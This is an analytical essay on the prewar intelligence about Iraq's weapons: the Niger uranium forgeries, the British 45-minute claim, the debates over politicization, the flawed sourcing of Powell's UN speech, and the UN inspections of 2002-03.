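Analysts treated tanker trucks at a depot as a sign of chemical weapons because Iraq had once used such trucks with them. But they also needed to know how often the trucks stood at depots that held no chemical weapons. In an invented example, ten of 100 depots hold chemical shells, and tankers stand at nine of those ten. If tankers also stand at 45 of the 90 ordinary depots, only nine of the 54 depots with tankers hold chemical shells, so seeing a tanker raises the probability that a depot holds them from 10 percent to about 17 percent. If tankers stand at only three ordinary depots, the probability rises to 75 percent.

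Any sign, whether a truck, an order for aluminum tubes or a data center's power supply, is therefore evidence of a weapons program only to the extent that it is more common at sites with a program than at sites without one. Several signs may also prove less than they seem to if they share an innocent cause. The risk of fire explains both the water truck and the graded soil, so an analyst who has already seen the truck learns little more from the soil.

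Nerve agents require particular phosphorus compounds, which the phosphates in fertilizer cannot replace. Pesticide makers use similar compounds, but far fewer factories need them than need chlorine, so large purchases would have been much stronger evidence. The Survey Group investigated four sites that it suspected of this kind of chemistry. It found a fertilizer plant that could not make the compounds, a company that diluted imported pesticides, an unfinished phosphorus plant, and a munitions factory with white phosphorus for illumination rounds. It had no credible indication that Iraq had bought, or tried to buy, large quantities of the compounds through its smuggling network.

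## Political pressure and the Niger uranium claim

Analysts made the mistakes about the tubes, Curveball and the tanker trucks, but they did so while their government was moving toward war. Critics accused the Bush administration of politicization, which means shaping intelligence judgments, or how officials present them, to suit a policy. Politicization can take at least four forms. Officials can order analysts to change a judgment, or create a climate in which analysts keep their doubts to themselves. They can selectively cite intelligence in public to support their policy. They can also decide on war before the agencies have written an estimate, so that the estimate serves mainly to justify the decision.

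An official may be guilty of only one of these. The claim that Iraq tried to buy uranium from Niger is a good case for telling them apart, because the Senate Intelligence Committee traced its handling almost day by day.

### The reports from Niger and the checks of 2002

On 15 October 2001 the CIA circulated a report from a foreign intelligence service, widely identified as Italy's, that Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium. The uranium was probably yellowcake, an ore concentrate that needs much more processing before it can be used in a bomb. In February 2002 the same service put the amount at 500 tons a year and supplied what it called the text of the agreement. It sent a third report in March, but never told the CIA how it had obtained any of this information.

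The State Department's intelligence bureau found the first report "highly suspect" because a French-led consortium controlled Niger's mines and Iraq would probably have been caught. CIA and DIA analysts were more impressed by the second report because it had more detail. It also matched older reports that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican had planned a trip to Niger in February 1999.

Vice President Dick Cheney read a DIA paper on the deal and asked what the CIA thought of it. Partly because of his question, the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a retired ambassador whose wife worked for the agency, to Niger in late February. The American ambassador there and a visiting general had just raised the subject with Niger's president, who assured them that his country wanted its uranium in safe hands. Wilson told the embassy that there was "nothing to the story."

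Ibrahim Mayaki, a former prime minister of Niger, told Wilson that he knew of no uranium contract with Iraq. But he said that in June 1999 a businessman had pressed him to meet an Iraqi delegation about "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. Mayaki met the Iraqis but let the matter drop because of the UN sanctions. A State Department analyst thought Wilson's report supported the bureau's doubts, while the CIA officer who handled it thought the Iraqi visit partly confirmed the original story.

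CIA and DIA analysts gave little weight to the denials because they expected Niger to deny a deal whether or not it had made one. That was sound reasoning, but French control of the mines was better evidence against a deal. Niger produced about 3,000 tons a year and could hardly have diverted 500 tons without the French-led consortium noticing. Cheney's question had not pushed anyone toward a conclusion. It had led to a useful check, Wilson's trip, but the CIA's briefer never told Cheney about it.

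### Out of one speech and into another

In the October estimate, the agencies wrote that Iraq had begun "vigorously trying to procure" uranium, echoing a DIA paper from the previous month. The Senate committee concluded that this overstated what the agencies knew, according to the Arms Control Association. The officer in charge of the nuclear section kept the claim out of the key judgments but left it in the text, so that "nobody can say we didn't connect the dots." The State Department's intelligence bureau called the claim "highly dubious", but after a change of format its dissent appeared about 60 pages away from the claim, among the arguments over the aluminum tubes.

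The CIA's own advice on the claim changed from week to week. The entries below come from the Senate Intelligence Committee.

| Date | Occasion | What CIA officials advised or wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2002 | Proposed statement by the president | Approved the claim that Iraq "was caught" trying to buy uranium, and added "up to" before 500 tons |
| 2 October | Deputy director's testimony to the Senate committee | The British had "stretched" the point, and the reports were not very credible |
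| 5 and 6 October | Bush's speech in Cincinnati | Remove the sentence, because the evidence is weak |
| 7 October | White House paper, never published | Suggested the wording "Sought uranium from Africa to feed the enrichment process" |
| 17 December | Review of Iraq's weapons declaration | Iraq had failed to acknowledge its efforts to get uranium from Niger |
| 17 January 2003 | Paper for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Attempts to buy African uranium were another sign of reconstitution |
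| Late January | State of the Union address | Protect the intelligence source; no objection to the claim itself |

The White House dropped the claim from the Cincinnati speech only after several warnings. After the CIA's first memorandum, the speechwriters took out the figure of 500 tons but kept the accusation. Tenet then telephoned Stephen Hadley, the deputy national security adviser, and told him that the president "should not be a fact witness on this issue". The CIA explained in a second memorandum that one of the two mines was flooded and the other was under French control, and that Iraq already had a large stock of uranium oxide. Bush gave the speech on 7 October without the claim.

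The two CIA analysts who had followed the Niger story most closely told the committee they had not helped review that speech. They still thought Iraq was probably seeking uranium in Africa, which helps explain why the agency kept using a claim that its director had called weak.

In January the speechwriters revived the uranium claim for the State of the Union address. Tenet received a printed draft the day before the speech and handed it to an assistant without reading it. The head of WINPAC discussed the uranium sentence by telephone with a National Security Council official. Both men said afterwards that they had discussed only how to protect a source, not whether the claim was true. They agreed that the president should cite the British government, which had already published the claim. On 28 January Bush said that the British government "has learned" that Saddam had recently sought significant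 quantities of uranium from Africa.

In October 2002, it would have been fair to describe citing the British government as a way to use a claim that American intelligence would not support. By January 2003, though, nobody in the agencies was asking the White House to leave the claim out. Hadley had received the October warnings, and said in July 2003 that he should have remembered them. The record fits carelessness at both the White House and the CIA at least as well as it fits a plan to deceive. But the White House had wanted the sentence in both speeches, and by saying in the State of the Union that the British had "learned" of the uranium effort, Bush presented it as fact.

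### The forged documents

On 9 October 2002, two days after the Cincinnati speech, an Italian journalist took copies of the supposed contract to the American embassy in Rome. Her source wanted 15,000 euros for them. A State Department analyst noticed a "funky" Niger embassy stamp. The same stamp appeared on an accompanying paper about a military campaign that the embassy was supposedly organizing from Rome, in which Iraq, Iran and others would fight the world's major powers.

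He offered copies to other agencies. The CIA put its set in a vault, and its analysts did not ask for the documents because they believed they already had the text. But the text was harder to discredit than the documents, which bore the stamps and came with the absurd companion paper. The three intelligence reports contained only small mistakes, such as two minor officials in the wrong posts and a Friday described as a Wednesday.

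On 13 January the State Department analyst told colleagues that the agreement was probably a hoax. The CIA's analysts then asked for the papers and received them on the 16th, twelve days before the State of the Union address. They saw inconsistencies but thought they should look into them before reporting their concerns.

The IAEA had asked for the evidence on 6 January. Within hours of receiving the documents, its experts found wrong dates and the names of officials who had not held the posts in question. ElBaradei told the Security Council on 7 March that the papers were forgeries. The CIA agreed four days later, according to the Arms Control Association, and the invasion began the following week.

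Britain has never withdrawn its version of the claim. Lord Butler's review found it "well-founded" on the intelligence available in 2002. The British had other reports about the 1999 visit to Niger, had not seen the forgeries when they wrote their dossier, and claimed only that Iraq had sought uranium. The Iraq Survey Group later found no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991. The two findings are compatible because Butler judged whether the government had grounds for its claim, while the Survey Group investigated what Iraq had done. The IAEA, however, said in 2004 that no government had given it information on Niger that appeared to come from anything other than the forged documents.

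### The British dossier and the 45 minutes

The British government published its dossier on 24 September 2002 as the work of its Joint Intelligence Committee, which had not issued public assessments before. In the foreword, Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The dossier stated several times that Iraq could deploy such weapons within 45 minutes of an order.

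The 45-minute claim came from a single report that reached British intelligence a few weeks earlier. Officials believed it referred to battlefield munitions, such as artillery shells. The dossier did not say this, and some newspapers reported that Iraq could strike British bases in Cyprus within 45 minutes. The intelligence service withdrew the report in 2004.

Lord Hutton, a judge who investigated the death of the government weapons expert David Kelly, published emails that show how the text changed. Blair's communications director, Alastair Campbell, pointed out that "may" in a passage on the 45-minute claim was weaker than the wording in the summary, and the committee's chairman tightened the passage. Blair's chief of staff objected to a statement that Saddam would use chemical or biological weapons if he thought his regime was under threat, because it suggested that only an attack would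 create the danger. The chairman removed that condition.

Butler nevertheless found no deliberate distortion. He thought the dossier went to the outer limits of the available intelligence without making the weaknesses of that intelligence clear. *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (Jervis, 2006) quotes Butler's verdict that the committee should not have used the 45-minute report "without stating what it was believed to refer to". Chilcot's inquiry agreed in 2016 that Blair's office had not improperly influenced the text. But it found that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty, and that the committee should have told Blair that the intelligence did not put the matter beyond doubt.

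The emails are hard to reconcile with a complete acquittal, unless "improper" means forcing the committee to accept something it rejected, which nobody had to do. *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization* (Rovner, 2008) explains that the committee seats intelligence chiefs beside policy officials and tries to reach agreement, so its papers carry no dissents. American agencies sit farther from policymakers and record their disagreements, which might be expected to protect them from political pressure.

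Rovner argues that it did not. In his theory, leaders politicize intelligence when they have publicly committed themselves to a disputed policy and face a group with the power to stop it. Bush needed support from Congress in the autumn of 2002, and Blair had to win over a doubtful Parliament. The two cases are not fully independent, because the governments were allies planning the same war and sharing much of the same intelligence.

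### Whether officials ordered analysts to change their judgments

The Senate committee reported in July 2004 that it had found no evidence that officials tried to "coerce, influence or pressure" analysts into changing their judgments on Iraq's weapons (quoted in OnTheIssues, 2004). The committee also cleared Cheney's visits to the CIA. The WMD Commission reached the same conclusion in *Case Study*, reporting that analysts "universally asserted" that political pressure had never caused them to change a judgment.

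The Senate committee interviewed more than 200 people and the commission interviewed hundreds more, so this is strong evidence that nobody gave such orders, but weaker evidence that nobody felt pressure. Analysts who had bent their conclusions to please the White House would have had to admit to professional misconduct, and some may not have noticed they were doing it. The Senate committee split over whether analysts had been pressured. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Question of Pressure Splits Panel*, Democrats who had signed the rest of the report declared a "major disagreement" and said there was ample evidence of intimidation.

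Part of the dispute is over how to define politicization. Slate's *The Big Idea* pointed to a footnote in which the commission defined it as the "alteration of analytical judgments under pressure to reach a particular conclusion". Under that definition, an analyst who never forms an unwelcome judgment has not been politicized. Slate mocked the commission for keeping to this definition after the commission itself had quoted an Energy Department official who said that his department had not wanted to deny before the war that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program.

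### A climate that discouraged doubt

Those who think policy influenced the analysis mostly describe pressure less direct than an order. From June 2002 Cheney and his chief of staff, Lewis Libby, regularly visited CIA headquarters, and one official told reporters that the visits had a "chill factor". A participant in a later meeting recalled that Libby questioned analysts about Iraq and al-Qaeda like a lawyer, asking whether they would change their view if a further report were true, then bringing up another, and then another. In August 2002 a Pentagon group that had been searching the files for links between Iraq and al-Qaeda briefed the CIA and criticized its work.

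The Senate Intelligence Committee defended this kind of questioning, arguing that officials who have to act on fragmentary reports should press analysts hard. Some analysts said the questions had prompted them to go back to reports they had overlooked, and none of those the committee interviewed called the questions unreasonable.

But reasonable questions can still bias the answers if officials ask them only about conclusions they dislike. If they send back every paper that finds no link and accept every paper that finds one, analysts will correct their mistakes in one direction only. Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence officer for the Middle East until 2005, made this argument, writing that the process becomes biased if policymakers keep urging analysts to "turn over only certain rocks". Cheney's question about Niger was different because he invited the CIA to find out whether a report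 was true.

The WMD Commission came close to Pillar's view when it conceded elsewhere in its report that analysts had worked in "an environment that did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom". But it blamed a belief that nearly everyone shared, while Pillar blamed officials who kept showing which answer they wanted. Both could have discouraged analysts from voicing doubts, and an analyst who stayed silent might not have known which was the reason.

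Rovner looks at timing and finds that the administration mostly ignored intelligence it disliked until the summer of 2002, when it began to need public support. Assessments for policymakers then became more definite, although the DIA still admitted in a paper on chemical weapons that summer that there was no reliable information on whether Iraq was making them. The Carnegie Endowment interpreted the change the same way and called the pressure "unusually intense".

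Given the timing, political pressure explains the tone of the estimates better than their content. Curveball's story had entered the agencies' joint assessments before Bush took office, and analysts began misreading the tubes in the spring of 2001 and the trucks in March 2002. By Rovner's own account, the administration was not yet trying to manipulate intelligence at any of these points. Pressure did not produce these conclusions, but it could have discouraged analysts from revisiting them.

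### What officials told the public

The administration's public use of intelligence is the best documented part of the charge. In October 2002 the CIA declassified some passages of the estimate that showed the agencies thought Saddam was unlikely to sponsor an attack on the United States unless it invaded Iraq. Newspapers reported that the CIA and the president disagreed. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, urged Tenet, the CIA director, to clear the matter up, and he told a New York Times reporter that there was no disagreement. He later regretted the statement because it made him look like "a partisan player".

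Rovner counts Rice's call as direct politicization, although it changed no analysis. He and the commission do not disagree about what happened, but the commission's definition of politicization would exclude the call.

The American inquiries of 2004 and 2005 had not covered this subject. Media Matters (2006) pointed out that the commission had not examined whether Bush lied, after a columnist claimed that it had cleared him. The White House had also refused to show the Senate committee the president's daily briefs, so the committee could not fully establish what Bush had read. Jessica Mathews, the president of the Carnegie Endowment, complained that the committee's 2004 report put the entire blame on the agencies by leaving out the administration's role.

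The committee published its findings on officials' public statements in June 2008, with two Republicans joining the Democratic majority. It compared five major speeches with the intelligence available at the time. Most of what officials had said about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons matched the agencies' judgments, which were themselves wrong, but the speeches often left out the agencies' disagreements and doubts. The agencies' reporting did not support statements that Iraq and al-Qaeda were partners, and it contradicted the suggestion that Saddam was ready to give terrorists such weapons.

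### A decision taken before the estimate

On 23 July 2002, ten weeks before the October estimate, Blair met his senior ministers and advisers to discuss Iraq. Sir Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just returned from Washington. According to the minutes, he reported that military action now seemed inevitable and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". The Sunday Times published the minutes in 2005, and they became known as the Downing Street memo.

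The phrase is a note-taker's record of one official's impression of his talks. Tenet wrote in his memoir that Dearlove had objected to the word "fixed" and had meant that people around Cheney were using the intelligence on al-Qaeda carelessly. The same minutes show that the British believed Saddam had the weapons, since they discussed what would happen if he used them on the first day of a war.

Other evidence supports the claim about timing. According to Rovner, Bush ordered the military to start planning an invasion more than a year before December 2002. The CIA began work on its unclassified paper about Iraq's weapons in the spring of 2002, months before senators asked for the classified estimate that should have come first. The title of the National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* makes the same point. Pillar, whose office started the CIA paper,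 later wrote that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made.

An early decision to invade does not show that officials knew Iraq had no such weapons. Jervis assumes they believed the weapons existed, but he is puzzled that American troops did not search for them carefully as they advanced, since terrorists might have taken them. He attributes this to incompetence. The planners had a list of 964 suspect sites, and Rovner writes that they gave priority to those that happened to be on the invasion route.

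### Where the findings conflict

The inquiries and their critics disagree most directly about how much political pressure contributed to the intelligence error. The commission ruled pressure out as a cause. Rovner thinks months of pressure encouraged the bias behind judgments such as the estimate of a 500-ton chemical stockpile. Jervis thinks pressure made the analysis worse but that it cannot explain the central mistake, because the intelligence services of countries that opposed the war made it too. He puts more weight on ordinary failures of reasoning, such as ignoring negative evidence and failing to test other explanations.

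His argument would be weaker if those services had merely repeated what Washington told them. President Jacques Chirac of France, one of the few leaders who doubted that the weapons existed, remarked that intelligence services "intoxicate each other". The spread of Curveball's story supports Chirac's view. But borrowed reports do not explain why governments with good reason to challenge the American case accepted so much of it. Those governments all started from the same assumption because of Saddam's record.

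The agencies' work on al-Qaeda also supports Jervis. Officials questioned analysts about Iraq's links to the group more persistently than about almost anything else, and the evidence was as fragmentary as it was on weapons. In June 2002 the CIA produced one paper that it described as "purposefully aggressive" in looking for connections. But the Senate Intelligence Committee judged the agency's main assessment of those links careful and measured, and that assessment's conclusions have held up far better than those on weapons. Before the questioning began, most analysts had not believed that Saddam and al-Qaeda were allied, though nearly all had believed that Iraq had the weapons.

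## Colin Powell's presentation to the United Nations

Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, six weeks before the invasion. He told the members that he was giving them facts and that every statement had "solid sources," according to the White House transcript, *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council* (2003). He had reason to think so, because he and his staff had just spent several days at CIA headquarters removing doubtful claims from the text. But the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that much of what the CIA had supplied or cleared for the speech was "overstated, misleading, or incorrect."

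### How the draft grew

Powell's speech began as an answer to Iraq's declaration of December 2002, some 12,000 pages in which Iraq denied having banned weapons. The National Security Council (NSC) asked the CIA early that month to prepare a response, and an analyst at WINPAC wrote a first version. On 28 December John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, and the senior intelligence officer for nuclear programs presented it to the NSC. The NSC found it less detailed than the October estimate and asked for material from that estimate and from newer intelligence. The nuclear officer then rewrote it as a speech, although nobody had decided who would give it. McLaughlin gave the NSC this draft in late January and said its own speechwriters would have to turn it into a policy speech.

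On 24 January the NSC asked for more evidence because it thought the nuclear case was weak. The nuclear officer faxed over passages from the October estimate the same day, including the uranium claim that Tenet had kept out of Bush's Cincinnati speech. He also sent a new argument, that Saddam had reportedly set conditions for using weapons of mass destruction and would have had no reason to do so if he had none. Four days later the officer learned that Powell would give the speech at the UN.

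Vice President Cheney's office sent the State Department's speechwriters a separate document of more than 40 pages setting out the case the administration wanted Powell to make, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws Cited in Powell's U.N. Speech on Iraq*. The Senate committee did not ask to see that document, and the CIA refused to hand over the first versions of its own draft, so the origin of some of the errors remains unclear.

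### The days at CIA headquarters

Powell and his officials worked on the NSC's version of the speech in late January and early February with senior intelligence officials and analysts from the CIA and the government's imagery agency. Participants described heated arguments. The group held a last meeting in New York the day before the speech.

A State Department official who took part said Powell's rule was to keep only corroborated intelligence, and that "single source information did not go in the speech." Two CIA participants told the Senate committee they had never heard of a ban on single sources. Another intelligence officer remembered Tenet telling him to make sure there was "good solid stuff" behind everything. CIA analysts did recall Powell dropping some claims because they came from one uncorroborated report.

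Powell avoided some embarrassments by leaving out claims from the CIA's draft. One was that Iraq had ordered aluminum tubes so precisely round that the pressure of his hand would ruin them. Energy Department engineers later said this was false because the tubes' walls were too thick and strong.

Two days before Powell's speech, the State Department's intelligence analysts warned that "multiple corroboration" hardly guaranteed that information about Iraq was authentic. They had already noticed that some reports about weapons material hidden in private homes seemed to repeat rumors or one another.

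### The State Department's objections

Those analysts had sent Powell a scorecard on 31 January. They rated the analytic merit of claims from one star, for plausible but not strong, to five, for a smoking gun, and marked others "WEAK". The committee counted 38 items that the analysts considered weak or unsubstantiated. Powell's team removed 28 of them or revised them enough to meet the objections, leaving ten.

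In a second memo, on 3 February, the analysts called the new draft "vastly improved" and listed the seven points that still worried them most. The committee judged that Powell's team then dealt with three. The other four stayed:

- Powell presented reports from human sources as fact, with phrases such as "we know that".
- He said that Iraqi agents were driving key files around in cars to keep them from the inspectors.
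- He said that a missile brigade had dispersed biological warheads.
- He said that the precision of the aluminum tubes far exceeded American requirements for comparable rockets.

Powell's speech included other claims that the analysts had marked weak in the first memo. He told the Council that Saddam's son Qusay had ordered banned weapons removed from the palaces, that Iraq had issued a false death certificate for a scientist, and that it was holding a dozen experts at one of Saddam's guest houses. He also said that workers from other military plants were to stand in for weapons experts who had been told to stay at home. He introduced the last three claims as facts "corroborated by many sources".

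The State Department's analysts doubted some claims about Iraq but accepted others. They gave five stars to the account of Iraq's past deception and thought there was an even chance that Iraq had a smallpox weapon. They suggested that Powell tell the Council that Iraq was still lying. They did not challenge the claim about mobile laboratories, the most dramatic in the speech. In the declassified part of their memo, they appear to comment on Curveball's story only once, to supply a missing date for the accident he described.

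### Six claims and the evidence behind them

| What Powell told the Council | Evidence behind it | Doubts on record before the speech | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Iraqi officers talked on 26 November about hiding a "modified vehicle" from inspectors | An intercepted conversation | State Department analysts agreed that the vehicle was banned, but presumed that it broke the Oil-for-Food rules. They thought it more likely to be air-defense than long-range missile equipment. | Searchers found no hidden Scuds and no chemical or biological stockpiles. |
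| A missile brigade had hidden launchers and biological warheads in palm groves | One CIA report, dated 11 January 2003 | "Highly questionable", according to the State Department's analysts | Searchers found no such warheads. |
| A truck caravan appeared at a biological site two days before inspections resumed, a sight almost never seen there | Satellite pictures | Some imagery analysts thought the activity routine. One told his supervisors informally. | The imagery agency kept to its view that the activity was unusual. The Senate committee said it should have told Powell about the disagreement. |
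| Iraq wanted to make magnets of the same weight as those in its old centrifuges | Attempts to buy a magnet factory | None recorded; earlier assessments had not made this comparison | The old magnets of that weight were made of a stronger material, for a centrifuge that Iraq could not have built from the aluminum tubes. |
| Iraq's drones were a threat, much as in the October estimate | Old projects and recent purchases | The Air Force dissented in October. The DIA and the Army had joined it by January. | The WMD Commission listed the drones' supposed biological mission among the errors. |
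| Iraq had trained al-Qaeda in the use of chemical and biological weapons | The statements of one prisoner | The DIA thought he was probably lying, and the CIA thought he was in no position to know. | He recanted in January 2004. |

Powell also played a recording from 30 January, in which an officer at Republican Guard headquarters told an officer in the field that inspectors were checking for forbidden ammunition. According to Powell's translation, the headquarters officer told him to clean out the scrap and abandoned areas, make sure nothing was there and then destroy the message. Powell took this as proof of a clean-up before the inspectors arrived. But he had just reminded the Council that inspectors had found 12 empty chemical warheads on 16 January, and that Iraq had promised on 20 January to search for more. An army keeping that promise would have sent a similar order. The instruction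 to destroy the message looks more like concealment and is the strongest evidence of it in the recording.

Some claims became stronger as the speech was drafted. The CIA had told the speechwriters that satellite images showed movement at the Al Musayyib depot as early as 1999. The State Department's writers changed this to say that the depot had been used to ship chemical weapons for at least three years, although the suspected shipments had all taken place in the spring of 2002. Powell added that a human source had confirmed the movement of chemical weapons there at the time of the satellite pictures, but that source's report covered August to November.

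The CIA did have a report that Saddam had authorized his field commanders to use chemical weapons, as Powell stated. The committee accepted that the intelligence supported this statement, but Iraq had no chemical weapons. Reviewers cannot catch this kind of mistake by comparing a speech with the files.

### The drones

The suspicion about drones came from Iraq's older projects. Before the 1991 war, Iraq had tried to turn a MiG-21 fighter into a pilotless aircraft that could spray biological agent, and it tested the idea once. In 1995 it started converting Czech-built L-29 training jets to fly without pilots, and analysts thought these might have the same purpose. The observed test flights stopped after an L-29 crashed in October 2000. Analysts then turned to Iraq's new small drones, which they thought might be a replacement.

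The agencies gave the Senate committee more than twenty intelligence reports on the small drones that predated the October estimate, and none suggested that Iraq probably meant to use them to deliver biological agent. At least eleven reports on the L-29s and the small drones described other purposes, including reconnaissance, air-defense training and attacks on American ships. The agencies admitted in the biological section of the estimate that they had no information linking the new drones to biological weapons, but they wrote in the key judgments that Iraq "probably" intended to use them to deliver biological agent.

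The Air Force was the only agency to dissent on the drones, but most analysts agreed with it. The State Department's drone analyst did not join the dissent because the estimate was moving quickly and the Air Force had already made the point. DIA analysts also thought the small drones were mainly for reconnaissance, but they considered a footnote unnecessary because the body of the estimate did not claim otherwise. The CIA explained that it had judged most Iraqi drones to be for reconnaissance or target practice, but had left this out because the estimate was about weapons of mass destruction. A reader of the key judgments therefore saw one service objecting to a view that few specialists held. The public version omitted that objection, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

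The fear that Iraq might send drones against the United States came mainly from an Iraqi effort to buy drone parts abroad, which had included mapping software that could plan routes only over American territory. In the October estimate, the agencies wrote that this "strongly suggests" Iraq was looking into attacks on the United States. By then CIA analysts had another possible explanation. The supplier had offered the software along with autopilots, so the buyer might not have known what he was ordering.

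One CIA analyst proposed deleting "strongly" on the day the agencies' leaders met to approve the estimate, but the suggestion reached the officer in charge after the meeting. Tenet and McLaughlin let the wording stand. The agencies softened the claim in another estimate in January 2003. Before Powell spoke, the DIA, the Army and the Air Force had recorded dissents even from the softer version, because they thought Iraq had wanted a general mapping capability.

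### The al-Qaeda training claim

Powell told the Council "the story of a senior terrorist operative" who had described how Iraq trained al-Qaeda in the use of these weapons, according to Açık Radyo's *Report Warned Bush Team About Intelligence Doubts*. The operative was Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a Libyan who had trained fighters for al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. The United States secretly handed him over to Egypt in January 2002. According to officials cited by OODA Loop (2005), he gave his most detailed account only after the transfer and later said he had invented it to escape harsh treatment.

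The DIA had doubted al-Libi within weeks. *Levin Says Newly Declassified Information Indicates Bush Administration's Use of Pre-War Intelligence* (2005), a press release from Senator Carl Levin, quotes the DIA's report of February 2002. Al-Libi could not name the Iraqis involved, the materials or the place of the training. The DIA thought he might know no more, but that it was "more likely" he was "intentionally misleading the debriefers", perhaps with stories that would keep them interested. The CIA publicly called the reporting "credible", a word as misleading here as it had been for Curveball, because the agency's classified view was that al-Libi was not in a position to know whether any training had taken place.

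The CIA withdrew the reports in February 2004, a month after al-Libi recanted, according to Pincus in the Washington Post (2005). In 2006, the Senate committee found no postwar information that the training had occurred, according to conclusions quoted on the blog Daily Kos. The committee also found that Saddam had distrusted al-Qaeda, refused all its requests for support and ordered his government not to deal with the group, according to a senator in the Congressional Record (2006).

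Levin called the administration's use of al-Libi's story deceptive. The documents show that two agencies had serious doubts about the story, but not that anyone told Powell about them. The DIA doubted the story because it lacked detail, but an honest prisoner might not have known more. Still, the story came only from al-Libi, so a ban on single-source claims would have kept it out of the speech.

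### Why the review missed so much

The reviewers mostly checked the speech against the agencies' own assessments, especially the October estimate, so they could spot departures from the estimate but had little chance of spotting errors in it. The nuclear officer told the Senate committee that the CIA agreed with all the intelligence in the final text and that he could not recall the agency wanting anything taken out. Some departures still got through, such as the comparison of the magnets.

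The Defense Department doctor who had met Curveball received the biological section of the speech on 2 or 3 February. On the 4th he emailed the deputy chief of the CIA's Iraq task force, objecting to all four sources for the mobile laboratories. He wrote that one of them "was deemed a fabricator. Need I say more?" They met that evening. The doctor says the deputy chief told him the speech was too far along to raise the matter, but the deputy chief could not remember saying this. The deputy chief took the remark about a fabricator for exaggeration and assumed that the biological analysts already knew of the doctor's concerns. He told the committee that the analysts had heard them so often that they "were not interested in hearing it again."

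The analyst who thought the truck caravan was routine had considered the disagreement minor and was surprised to hear the disputed claim in Powell's speech. His agency had no procedure for independently reviewing disagreements among its analysts.

Removing 28 bad claims improved the draft but also made the remaining claims look safer than they were. The State Department's analysts were mostly judging whether a claim was plausible. They could recognize that an intelligence agent would struggle to pass as a nuclear physicist in front of UN experts, but they had no such reason to reject truck-mounted germ plants, which inspectors had suspected since the early 1990s. False claims therefore stayed in the draft when they matched what nearly everybody believed about Iraq. If Powell's team had asked which American had met each source, it would have reached the doctor.

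### The reaction and the regrets

Powell did not win over the governments he most needed. China, Russia and France still called for a political settlement that day (RFE/RL, 2003). Council members seemed united in wanting Iraq disarmed but differed on how much more time to give it, according to *Security Council United on Need to Disarm Iraq*, a report from an American government news service (Aita, 2003). The Council never passed a resolution authorizing the invasion.

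In May 2004 Powell said that "the sourcing was inaccurate and wrong, and in some cases deliberately misleading", and that he regretted it. That July a State Department spokesman still defended the invasion as the right decision, according to the Los Angeles Times. A department official told the newspaper that Powell had learned of the doctor's warnings only recently, when Tenet told him that the Senate report would describe the problems with Curveball. In 2012 Powell wrote that the evidence in the October estimate had been mostly circumstantial.

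Powell's remark about deliberately misleading sourcing may mean only that informants lied, so it does not necessarily support the charge by Wilkerson, his former chief of staff, that someone deliberately misled Powell. Tenet told the Senate committee that any concerns about the sources should have gone to Powell and might have led to a healthy debate, "but it did not come to the table."

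## The inspections of 2002 and 2003 and the meaning of finding nothing

UN inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002 and worked there until 17 March 2003. They were checking the intelligence agencies' claims on the ground while Powell's staff checked his speech against the agencies' files. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, led UNMOVIC, which looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei led the IAEA, which was responsible for nuclear inspections. Blix had run the IAEA from 1981 to 1997, so he was in charge when its inspectors visited Tuwaitha and did not notice the calutrons.

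### Nearly four months of searching

The figures in the table come from Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003), the IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) and the two directors' statements to the Security Council.

| | UNMOVIC | IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 731 | 237 |
| Sites | 411 | 148 |
| Sites never inspected before | 88 | 27 |
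| Interviews | 14 private interviews, out of 54 requested | 17 people, two of whom agreed to talk alone and without a tape recorder |
| Result | No evidence of weapons programs or of significant banned stocks, apart from missiles | No evidence or plausible indication of a revived nuclear program |
| Further time wanted | Months | Two to three months |

UNMOVIC's inspectors arrived without notice. Blix (2003) said in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003* that they had seen no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew in advance where inspectors were going. By then UNMOVIC had taken more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples and screened three-quarters of them. The results were consistent with what Iraq had declared.

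The IAEA's methods were well suited to finding a nuclear program. Its staff drove a radiation detector about 8,000 km around Iraq and copied 100 gigabytes of data from trading companies and factory purchasing departments. Their survey of the country's rivers was sensitive enough to detect radioactive material from hospitals. They also found positive signs that no program existed. Industry had decayed at most of the sites, and fewer than a third of the people who had worked on centrifuges before 1991 were still at the company that took over from their group.

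UNMOVIC's main achievement was getting Iraq to start destroying its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which Iraq had declared but insisted were legal. "We are not watching the breaking of toothpicks," Blix (2003) told the Security Council on 7 March in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*. Iraq had destroyed 72 missiles by the time the inspectors were about to leave, according to UN News' *UN inspectors supervise destruction of more banned Iraqi missiles*. But half of the declared warheads and 98 percent of the engines were still intact, as Blix (2003) reported that June in *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council*.

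Blix's reports became more favorable to Iraq. On 27 January he said that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, and Powell (2003) repeated the remark in *Briefing on the Iraq Weapons Inspectors' 60-Day Report* the same day. By 7 March Blix saw an "acceleration of initiatives" from Iraq, including new documents, excavations and lists of witnesses, though he added that cooperation three or four months late could not be called "immediate".

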